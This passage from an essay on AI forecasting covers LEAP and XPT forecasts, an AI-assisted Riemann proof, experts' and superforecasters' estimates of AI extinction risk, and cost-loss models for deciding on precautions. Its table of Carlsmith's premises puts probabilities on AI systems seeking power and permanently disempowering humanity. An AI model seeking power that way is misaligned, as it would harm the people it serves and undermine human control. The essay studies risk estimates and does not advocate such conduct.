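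The forecasts look far too low, but neither proof yet counts under LEAP's resolution criteria. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute declares it solved. The institute will not consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it (*Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2018).

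A solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", even though AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. An expert who gave 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, while one who gave 0% because he thought AI was hopeless at original mathematics will get a perfect score of 0.

The answer for 2030 is still uncertain. A solution would have to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028 and win general acceptance within about two years. The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the bodies responsible for Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, but that no paper explained it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December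 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the proof but predicted an "arduous" path to human understanding and defended its "unhurried" process. The institute has so far recognised only one solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after publication, and a similar wait would take the Riemann proof well past 2030.

If AI only assisted, LEAP also requires five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably could not have been produced without it. Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Specialists could reasonably disagree about whether he would have found it himself.

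So we can't yet say that 20% was a bad forecast of the event LEAP defined. The experts' reasons are easier to check. Those who gave low forecasts because of the two-year rule were right about 2027 and may be right about 2030. Others argued that current AI could not do creative mathematics of this kind, or that it would need an entirely new architecture. The 2026 proofs count strongly against the first claim. They also count against the second, unless Claude and OpenAI's system both have such an architecture.

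Experts also had to decide whom to believe. Many experts with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve a Millennium problem within a year or a year and a half. Journalists later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. One expert cited the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Hassabis's timing was off by only a couple of months, although a rival company announced the solution. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030, mostly because of Hassabis. He was surprised that the median superforecaster gave only 20.5%.

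The forecast date depends on the definition. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't count because Alpöge was involved, so these forecasters could turn out to be right about the date even if they had little idea that a proof was five months away.

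### Adoption, money and politics

Forecasts about how people will respond to AI have a more mixed record than forecasts about what it can do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI revenue growth, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI.

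An older scenario had a similar pattern of successes and failures. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that its technical predictions held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents and work in teams. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Nardo thinks people predicted technical progress well by taking steady trends seriously, even when the trends pointed to outcomes that sounded like science fiction, and that this method works poorly for politics. The scenario became famous partly because it did well, so it makes forecasts look more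 accurate than they usually are. Its political failures are stronger evidence for the same reason.

Well-known people have often overestimated how quickly AI would advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would achieve a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four false predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

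The one correct prediction was about a test, and three of the four wrong ones were about work. This fits the idea that AI systems gain abilities before workplaces change, but five predictions chosen because they drew attention are weak evidence. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 only that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. He gave no probability, so his prediction can't be scored properly.

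Most of LEAP's forecasts about adoption concern 2027 or later. Some conflict sharply with company leaders' warnings. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could raise overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% that past trends would suggest.

Forecasts about driverless taxis will be tested sooner. In late 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He argues that AI's capabilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because companies have to build the cars and deal with each city's regulations. For 2030, the median expert expected 20%, close to his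 figure, but the median superforecaster expected only 8%. If the 2027 share is near 2%, the experts will have repeated the kind of mistake that the XPT's experts made about hydrogen.

### Looking for the most accurate forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute intends to use questions like these to identify the most accurate forecasters on the panel. When it launched LEAP, it said that answers due by the end of 2025 would also let it compare groups of experts. After the programming survey, its staff wrote that they were "excited to identify" the most accurate forecasters and see what they believed about other topics.

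A ranking based mainly on capability questions would probably favour whoever expected the fastest progress. For example, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted that AI would solve at least 60% of the hard programming problems by 2030, and they are likely to score well on questions about almost every recent benchmark. Some of them may understand AI unusually well, while others may expect every technology to advance quickly. Forecasts about driverless taxis could help to distinguish the two groups, because a panelist who correctly predicted both fast progress in programming and a slow spread of taxis was not simply optimistic about all technology. The institute would have to score capability and adoption separately to see this, since a single average would hide the difference.

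### Harm

Forecasts of harm from AI have much less of a track record. The institute lists nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the subjects of the 38 resolved XPT questions, but not harm caused by AI. LEAP began only in 2025, and its launch plan left questions about AI incidents and harms for a later survey. There are too few results to say whether forecasters have tended to overestimate or underestimate such harms.

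Some capability forecasts concern abilities that could contribute to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that AI had crossed a threshold relevant to biological risk in early 2025, although most experts had expected this no earlier than 2030. Crossing the threshold did not itself harm anyone. Whether such an ability leads to deaths also depends on who has access to it, what safeguards companies use and how governments respond, and people have predicted political responses less well than benchmark scores. Someone who underestimated AI's abilities could therefore still have overestimated the harm. Short-term accuracy in the XPT doesn't show whether higher or lower estimates of long-term risk are more credible, because the more accurate participants did not consistently give either.

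More XPT questions come due in 2030, but few will fill this gap. Participants expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then, and forecast whether nuclear weapons would cause significant casualties. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will be another test of which group judged AI's progress better, but it won't show whether AI has hurt anyone.

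## Does a good short-term record show whose long-term risk forecasts to trust?

Hardly any forecasts of harm from AI can be checked yet, so a reader choosing between forecasts of 3% and 0.38% may look at the forecasters' records on other questions. Superforecasters' records mostly cover short periods. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most evidence on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions up to two years ahead. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The XPT's participants forecast extinction by 2100, which was 78 years away, more than 130 times as long.

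### How far apart the forecasters are

The XPT asked about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, as well as extinction. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, but as a ratio, their disagreement about AI was not much larger. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results pointed out that domain experts gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The institute also found that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. So knowledge of AI can't explain all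 of the disagreement. Part of it seems to be about how fragile humanity is, or about how people use small percentages. The groups also came from different circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, and some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't argued hard enough. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran the smaller project that Karger later described in his interview. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

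The forecasters estimated the risk of "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so we can't infer from this gap how common either view is. But well-prepared people can argue at length and still give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 150. The disagreements within each camp were also large. The least worried member of the concerned group was much closer to the most worried sceptic than to most of her own group.

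### What they disagreed about

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each camp for the other's best arguments, the summaries largely matched what the other camp had written. The camps also didn't differ mainly about the next few years. They proposed about 250 questions, most of which would resolve by 2030, and estimated how the answers to the best ones would change their minds. One of the strongest was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

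Both camps also thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned camp's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that AI systems might not aim to harm people, that people would probably find ways to control them, and that killing everyone would be extremely hard.

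The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. The researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which could leave billions of survivors. The concerned camp's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The ratio between these medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is wider.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from general views about the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. A forecaster's score for predicting AI benchmark results is little help in judging which of these starting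 points is better.

A separate exercise shows more precisely where superforecasters disagree with someone more worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment then asked superforecasters to do the same. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives both sets of numbers.

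| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% | 25% |
| AI permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
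| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters. Multiplying the last three gives 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. So they were twice as pessimistic as he was about the conditions for danger, and about fifty times as optimistic about what would follow. (All six rows multiply to 5% for Carlsmith, which was his published estimate, and 0.2% for the superforecasters. They gave 1% when asked for an overall figure, since the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the whole.)

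Results on AI benchmarks bear mainly on the first row, where the superforecasters already gave the higher estimate. They are almost no evidence about the fifth, where the estimates differ most. Carlsmith considers the last row largely a matter of philosophy, which no forecasting record could settle. He lowered his own estimate somewhat after seeing the superforecasters' estimates, but remained unsure how far to defer to them on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

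### The direct test

In a more direct check using the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the comparison gave no reason to prefer 0.38% over 3%, or the reverse.

If all 169 participants had scores, and those scores were unrelated to their estimates of risk, we would expect a sample correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of cases. A strong link would therefore have been hard to miss. The better forecasters in this tournament didn't worry less about risk, which weakens the case for favouring the superforecasters' figure on the grounds that better forecasters do.

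But a weaker link could easily have escaped notice, because a score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. If a share R of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If R is one quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15, and a test with 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time.

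The mixture of subjects could also hide a relationship between short-term accuracy and fear of AI. If the people who expected rapid technological change were also the most afraid of AI, their better scores on the AI questions and worse scores on the climate ones could have cancelled out. Scoring only the AI questions would avoid this, but would leave only a handful of closely related results.

Even thousands of short-term questions can't show which side forecasts better if both sides give the same answers. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, XPT experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. The null result may therefore mean that the questions didn't cover what the two groups disagree about, so it is no reason to think that the high and low estimates of extinction risk are equally credible.

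One measure of skill, accuracy in predicting other people's forecasts, was associated with lower estimates of risk. Among the experts, the top fifth by this measure gave AI a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the AI experts' overall median. But superforecasters outperformed experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

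If the people who predicted opinion well gave low estimates because they were good forecasters in general, we would expect the people who scored best on real events to have given low estimates too. The resolved questions show no sign of this, though the scores are too noisy to rule it out. Familiarity with a mostly sceptical group of participants is at least as good an explanation.

### Does underestimating AI progress mean underestimating AI risk?

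XPT participants gave low probabilities to several AI results that soon happened, and superforecasters gave the lowest. Whether these misses mean that their estimates of AI risk are also too low depends on how much more dangerous they think fast progress is.

LEAP put this question to its panel in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as in the XPT, if progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. The median expert answered:

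| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

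Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

AI then passes a test six times as likely to be passed in a rapid world as in a slow one. Her odds on rapid progress rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance, and her overall estimate becomes

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

This calculation leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario, and group medians don't strictly combine in this way, but the direction is clear. If she was too sceptical about progress and thinks progress is dangerous, she should raise her estimate of the risk, and here the surprise almost doubles it.

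A sceptic might put the risk at 0.02% if progress is slow and 0.1% if it is rapid. The same surprise would raise her overall estimate from 0.036% to 0.068%. That is the same proportional increase as the other forecaster's, but her estimate is still a hundred times lower. To argue that it should be much higher, we would have to show that she is wrong about how dangerous powerful AI would be once it existed, and a benchmark result doesn't show that.

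A survey of participants after the XPT suggests that real forecasters think in a similar way. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI had arrived by 2070. Among a smaller group of experts, the same assumption raised the median from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about 9 times the superforecasters' without the assumption and 6 times with it, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain some of their disagreement but not most of it.

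Surprising progress can also coincide with lower estimates of risk. The 2023 project took place just after GPT-4 came out, yet six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their risk forecasts during it and none raised them. Three of the six said that policymakers and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of them lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. Some LEAP panelists similarly expected that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who underestimated both AI progress and the response to it could therefore have estimated the risk about right.

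### Forecasts over 25 years

Few long-range forecasts have known outcomes, but some forecasts about world politics do. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, all of these forecasts could be scored.

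A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters distinguished countries where an event happened from countries where it didn't. For nuclear weapons, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen country that acquired them had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen country that hadn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

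| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast more accurately than non-specialists at five years, and their advantage was larger at 25. On borders, where specialists had no advantage even at five years, accuracy fell faster as the time horizon lengthened. These results are the best evidence here that a short-term record can carry over to the long term. But the short-term and long-term forecasts were about the same event in the same countries. Nobody has the equivalent record for AI, which would be one of forecasting AI catastrophes over five years.

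Tetlock and colleagues take up a suggestion from the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are fairly regular but not obvious. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can learn to check for them. Borders change for too many local reasons for a specialist to do the same. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), Paul Poast similarly suggests that expertise helps with proliferation because it is a technical subject.

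AI risk depends partly on whether engineers can make a powerful system safe, a technical question that favours AI experts. It also depends on whether governments would stop a dangerous system and whether people would survive an attack by one. These are questions about politics and war, on which AI experts have no obvious advantage. Neither group has a list of past AI catastrophes from which to learn the warning signs.

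The study has weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were small, the forecasters were rushed, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only three of the 23 places in the proliferation results became nuclear powers. Specialists had given Pakistan, North Korea and India an average probability of 71% to 75% over 25 years, and generalists 51% to 54%. But specialists had also given Iran 52%. The researchers warn that if Iran had built a bomb and prompted its neighbours to do the same, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared quickly.

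The measure is also limited because it depends only on how forecasters rank the cases. Someone who divided all her probabilities by ten would get exactly the same score. Skill at ranking countries therefore doesn't settle the main dispute over AI, in which AI experts and superforecasters disagree about whether a single risk is 3% or a fraction of that.

### What the 2030 questions could settle

The XPT questions due in 2030 cover subjects including the arrival of advanced AI, the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force, and software's share of the American economy. With these results, the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, and whether their views about extinction are distinctive. If the ranking of forecasters changes completely by 2030, it would be hard to justify using either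 ranking to choose a forecast for 2100. If it stays much the same, short-term records will deserve more weight, although the questions will still cover only about a tenth of the period to 2100.

Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. A reader who trusts the two groups equally might put the risk of extinction from AI at 1.69%, halfway between their medians. If Bostrom says AGI exists, she would give the experts 90% of the weight, because they thought this nine times as likely as the superforecasters did, and her estimate would rise to 2.74%. If he doesn't, her estimate would fall only to 1.63%, because the experts gave that outcome a 91% chance and the superforecasters 99%. Both calculations assume that the group with better judgement about AGI also has better judgement about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute does not know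 how much more we should trust one camp in its 2023 project about 2100 if that camp turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

Forecasts of actual harm would be a closer test. In the 2026 survey, LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly one in three by then. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about this event, although in 2022 they had been far less worried about catastrophe and extinction. The panels and dates differ, but the contrast suggests that the two groups disagree more about whether people will contain serious harm from AI than about whether it will occur. We would learn more about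 containment from several such events, with a record of who had expected them to be contained, than from another benchmark.

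## When does a more accurate forecast lead to a better decision?

Even if we knew which forecast of AI risk was the most accurate, it would have value, in Murphy's sense, only if it helped somebody make a better decision. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes his remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value". How much a user gains from a forecast depends on what she can do about the danger, what that costs and how much she could lose.

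### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have worked on this problem since the early twentieth century with a simple model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out. A user will lose an amount L if some event happens. She can prevent the loss by paying C beforehand. If the event has probability p, going unprotected costs her pL on average, so she should protect herself when pL is greater than C, or

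p > C/L

The ratio C/L is her cost-loss ratio. Differences in this ratio explain why the airline dispatcher should load spare fuel at a 10% chance of fog while the flying school should go ahead with its lessons. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to checking an answer before releasing it. If there is a 30% chance that the answer is faulty, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

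The value of a set of forecasts is the saving they bring, as a share of the saving that perfect forecasts would bring:

value = (expense without forecasts − expense with them) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

A user without forecasts is assumed to know the base rate, so she either always protects herself or never does, whichever is cheaper. Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, forecasts that make her neither better nor worse off have a value of 0, and forecasts that make her worse off have a negative value.

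### A thousand AI releases

Suppose companies release 1,000 AI systems, and 20 of them will do serious harm unless the developer adds extra safeguards first. Two forecasters assess every system before release.

| | Warnings | Probability given | Harmful systems among them | Probability given to the rest | Harmful systems among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1.1% | 11 |
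| Forecaster B | 100 | 19% | 19 | 0.1% | 1 |

Both are well calibrated. A's average Brier score is about 0.012 and B's is about 0.016, so A is more accurate. Always forecasting the base rate of 2% would score 0.0196.

Suppose each harmful system does $100 million of damage and safeguards cost $5 million per system, so the cost-loss ratio is 5%. A regulator with no forecasts would not require safeguards, because the 2% base rate of harm is below that ratio. With forecasts, she requires safeguards for every system that gets a warning.

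| | Safeguards ($ million) | Damage ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Forecaster A | 50 | 1,100 | 1,150 | 0.45 |
| Forecaster B | 500 | 100 | 600 | 0.74 |
| Perfect forecasts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Forecaster B is less accurate than A but worth much more, because B misses only one harmful system while A misses 11. Four out of five of B's warnings are wrong, but safeguards are cheap enough that this doesn't matter.

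If safeguards cost $50 million, A's forecasts become more valuable than B's. The cost-loss ratio is now 0.5, so B's 19% warnings no longer justify action and have no value. A's warnings still justify action, and following them costs $1,600 million in total, compared with $2,000 million without forecasts and $1,000 million with perfect ones. This gives A a value of 0.4.

B is worth more to anyone with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.1% and 11%, and A is worth more to anyone with a ratio between 11% and 90%. The Brier score favours A because it gives equal weight to every ratio from 0 to 1. Murphy proved in 1966 that if users with equal potential losses were spread evenly over that range, the Brier skill score would equal their total saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. That score is 40% for A and 16% for B.

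Real users' cost-loss ratios are probably not spread evenly. Richardson lists the few published estimates, which are 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading spare aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Nearly all of these users would do better with B. Richardson also gives a real case with the same 2% base rate. Forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead had a Brier skill score of only 6%, but their value to the users they suited best was about 0.6.

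The log score ranks B first, at −0.056 against −0.064 for A. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of users' losses over all possible thresholds for action. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%. The choice of score therefore determines which users' decisions count most. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends making this choice openly, by scoring forecasts only over the range of thresholds that users might have. If that range is 0 to 10%, B scores better than A even under the Brier score.

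More accurate forecasts can even harm a user if the measure of accuracy doesn't suit her needs. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, point out that a forecaster can catch a larger share of dangerous events just by issuing more warnings, which costs money for users for whom false alarms are expensive. Peirce's measure, which gave Finley's tornado warnings 0.523, avoids this problem. Richardson shows that it equals the value of yes-or-no forecasts to the user who gains most from them, whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Finley's warnings could therefore have been worth 52% as much as perfect ones to someone with a ratio of 1.8%. They were worth nothing to someone with a ratio above 28%, because only 28% of his warnings came true.

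All these figures assume that users respond to forecasts perfectly. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn by trial and error how far to trust a forecast, and finds that they gain less than perfect users would, especially if their cost-loss ratios are intermediate. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* allows for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. This could happen with B, which gives 81 false alarms in 100 warnings. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, B remains worth more than A only if the regulator acts on at least 61% of B's warnings.

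### When one forecaster is better for everyone

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible user. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, applies Blackwell's result to well-calibrated forecasters. One forecaster is at least as good as a second for every user if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts could imitate the second one's. Suppose an assistant passes on A's forecasts but loses half of the warnings at random, and forecasts 1.6% for every system without a surviving warning. The assistant is still well calibrated, but nobody should prefer his forecasts to A's.

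We can test the condition without inventing an assistant. Let F(t) be the share of a forecaster's probabilities that are no higher than t. A is at least as good as B for everyone if

∫₀ᶜ F_A(t) dt ≥ ∫₀ᶜ F_B(t) dt

for every c between 0 and 1. Each integral is the amount that a user with cost-loss ratio c saves per case, as a share of L, compared with always protecting herself. At c = 0.05 it is 0.0385 for A and 0.0440 for B. At c = 0.5 it is 0.4840 for A and 0.4800 for B. Neither forecaster is ahead at both points, so neither is better for everyone.

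In many pairs of forecasters, neither is better for every user. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares real forecasts of solar flares and finds two systems whose ranking depends on the scoring rule. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) recommends plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. If the curves cross, the choice between the forecasters depends on which thresholds matter to the user.

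A user who can consult both forecasters may not have to choose between them. In an example of DeGroot's, two well-calibrated experts only ever forecast 25% or 75%. The event always happens when they agree, even if both say 25%, and never happens when they disagree. Someone who sees both forecasts can therefore predict the event perfectly, even though each expert alone is a mediocre guide. The forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters probably won't combine this neatly, but if the two groups make different mistakes, a reader could learn more from both than from the more accurate group alone.

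### Who needs to know whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%?

Suppose a precaution would eliminate the risk of extinction from AI. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should take it if it costs less than 0.38% of the loss from extinction, and someone who accepts the AI experts' 3% should take it if it costs less than 3%. Both would take a precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss and reject one that costs 5%. The choice of forecast changes the decision only if the cost is between 0.38% and 3% of the loss.

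Different people can have different thresholds for the same precaution. An AI company that would bear only a tenth of the damage from a disaster compares the cost of the precaution with a tenth of the loss, so its threshold is ten times society's. If society's threshold is 0.2%, both forecasts justify the precaution for society. The company's threshold is then 2%, which lies between the two forecasts, so its decision depends on which one it uses. Richardson adds that risk-averse people, probably the majority, will act at probabilities below C/L.

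Forecasters also find it hard to help users with very low thresholds, who need them to distinguish between very small probabilities. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that weather models had difficulty adding value for several kinds of event when the user's cost-loss ratio was below 1%.

Few precautions would remove the whole risk. If a measure removes only a share f of it, the user should compare its cost with the loss that it can prevent, so the threshold becomes

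p > C/(fL)

Doswell and Brooks describe the extreme case of a farmer who gets less than an hour's warning of hail. He can do almost nothing to save his crops, so f is close to zero and even an excellent forecast is nearly worthless to him.

Applying this to extinction requires a figure for L. American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). For 340 million Americans, this comes to $3.4 quadrillion. That figure leaves out foreigners, future generations and the discount for a loss that may be decades away. We now consider measures that would each remove one hundredth of the risk.

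| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Worthwhile at 0.38%? | Worthwhile at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% | Yes | Yes |
| $500 billion | 1.5% | No | Yes |
| $2 trillion | 5.9% | No | No |

At this valuation, the two forecasts lead to different decisions about measures that cost between roughly $130 billion and $1 trillion. The cost should include any benefits that people lose, such as medical advances delayed by a rule that slows AI down. The value of f may be as hard to estimate as p. If the $10 billion measure removed one ten-thousandth of the risk instead of one hundredth, its threshold would be 2.9%, and whether to adopt it would depend on which forecast was used.

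### Waiting for better information

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning it before she decides. When safeguards cost $5 million, B's forecasts save an average of $1.4 million per release, so the regulator should pay up to that amount for them, and up to $1.9 million for perfect forecasts. Information that could not change her decision would be worth nothing.

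Suppose a government thinks that 0.38% and 3% are equally likely to be the right figure for AI risk, and a precaution that removes the risk costs 1% of the loss. The average of the two figures is 1.69%, so it should act. But if it could first learn which was right, it would act only half the time. Its expected cost would be

½ × 1% + ½ × 0.38% = 0.69%

of the loss, instead of 1%. Settling the dispute is therefore worth 0.31% of the loss. If the precaution cost 0.1%, the government would take it in either case, and settling the dispute would be worth nothing.

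Waiting is itself risky if the danger can arrive in the meantime. Suppose that by the time the government has its answer, it is too late to prevent a share w of the risk. There is an even chance that the true risk is 3%, in which case the delay adds 3% × w to the expected loss. On average, then, the delay adds 1.5% × w. Waiting is better only if this is less than 0.31%, so w must be below about a fifth.

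Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, warn against the "delay fallacy", the belief that we should put off a decision because we will know more later. They wrote about Covid-19 at a time when some scientists wanted better data before governments acted. They argue that evidence of an extreme event often arrives too late to use. The calculation above supports their argument when the danger grows quickly, but it also shows that waiting can be sensible when the precaution is expensive and delay does little harm. The same reasoning can favour delaying the technology instead of the precaution. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that slower adoption can be best when a new technology's harms are irreversible.

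### How much to spend

Governments usually choose how much to spend on a danger, not just whether to act. Jones, an economist at Stanford, models this choice for AI. He assumes that people will develop AI in any case, and that there is a single moment, about ten years away, at which it may kill everyone. Until then, an average American gives up a share of her income each year to reduce the risk. If total spending is x, the risk is

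δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

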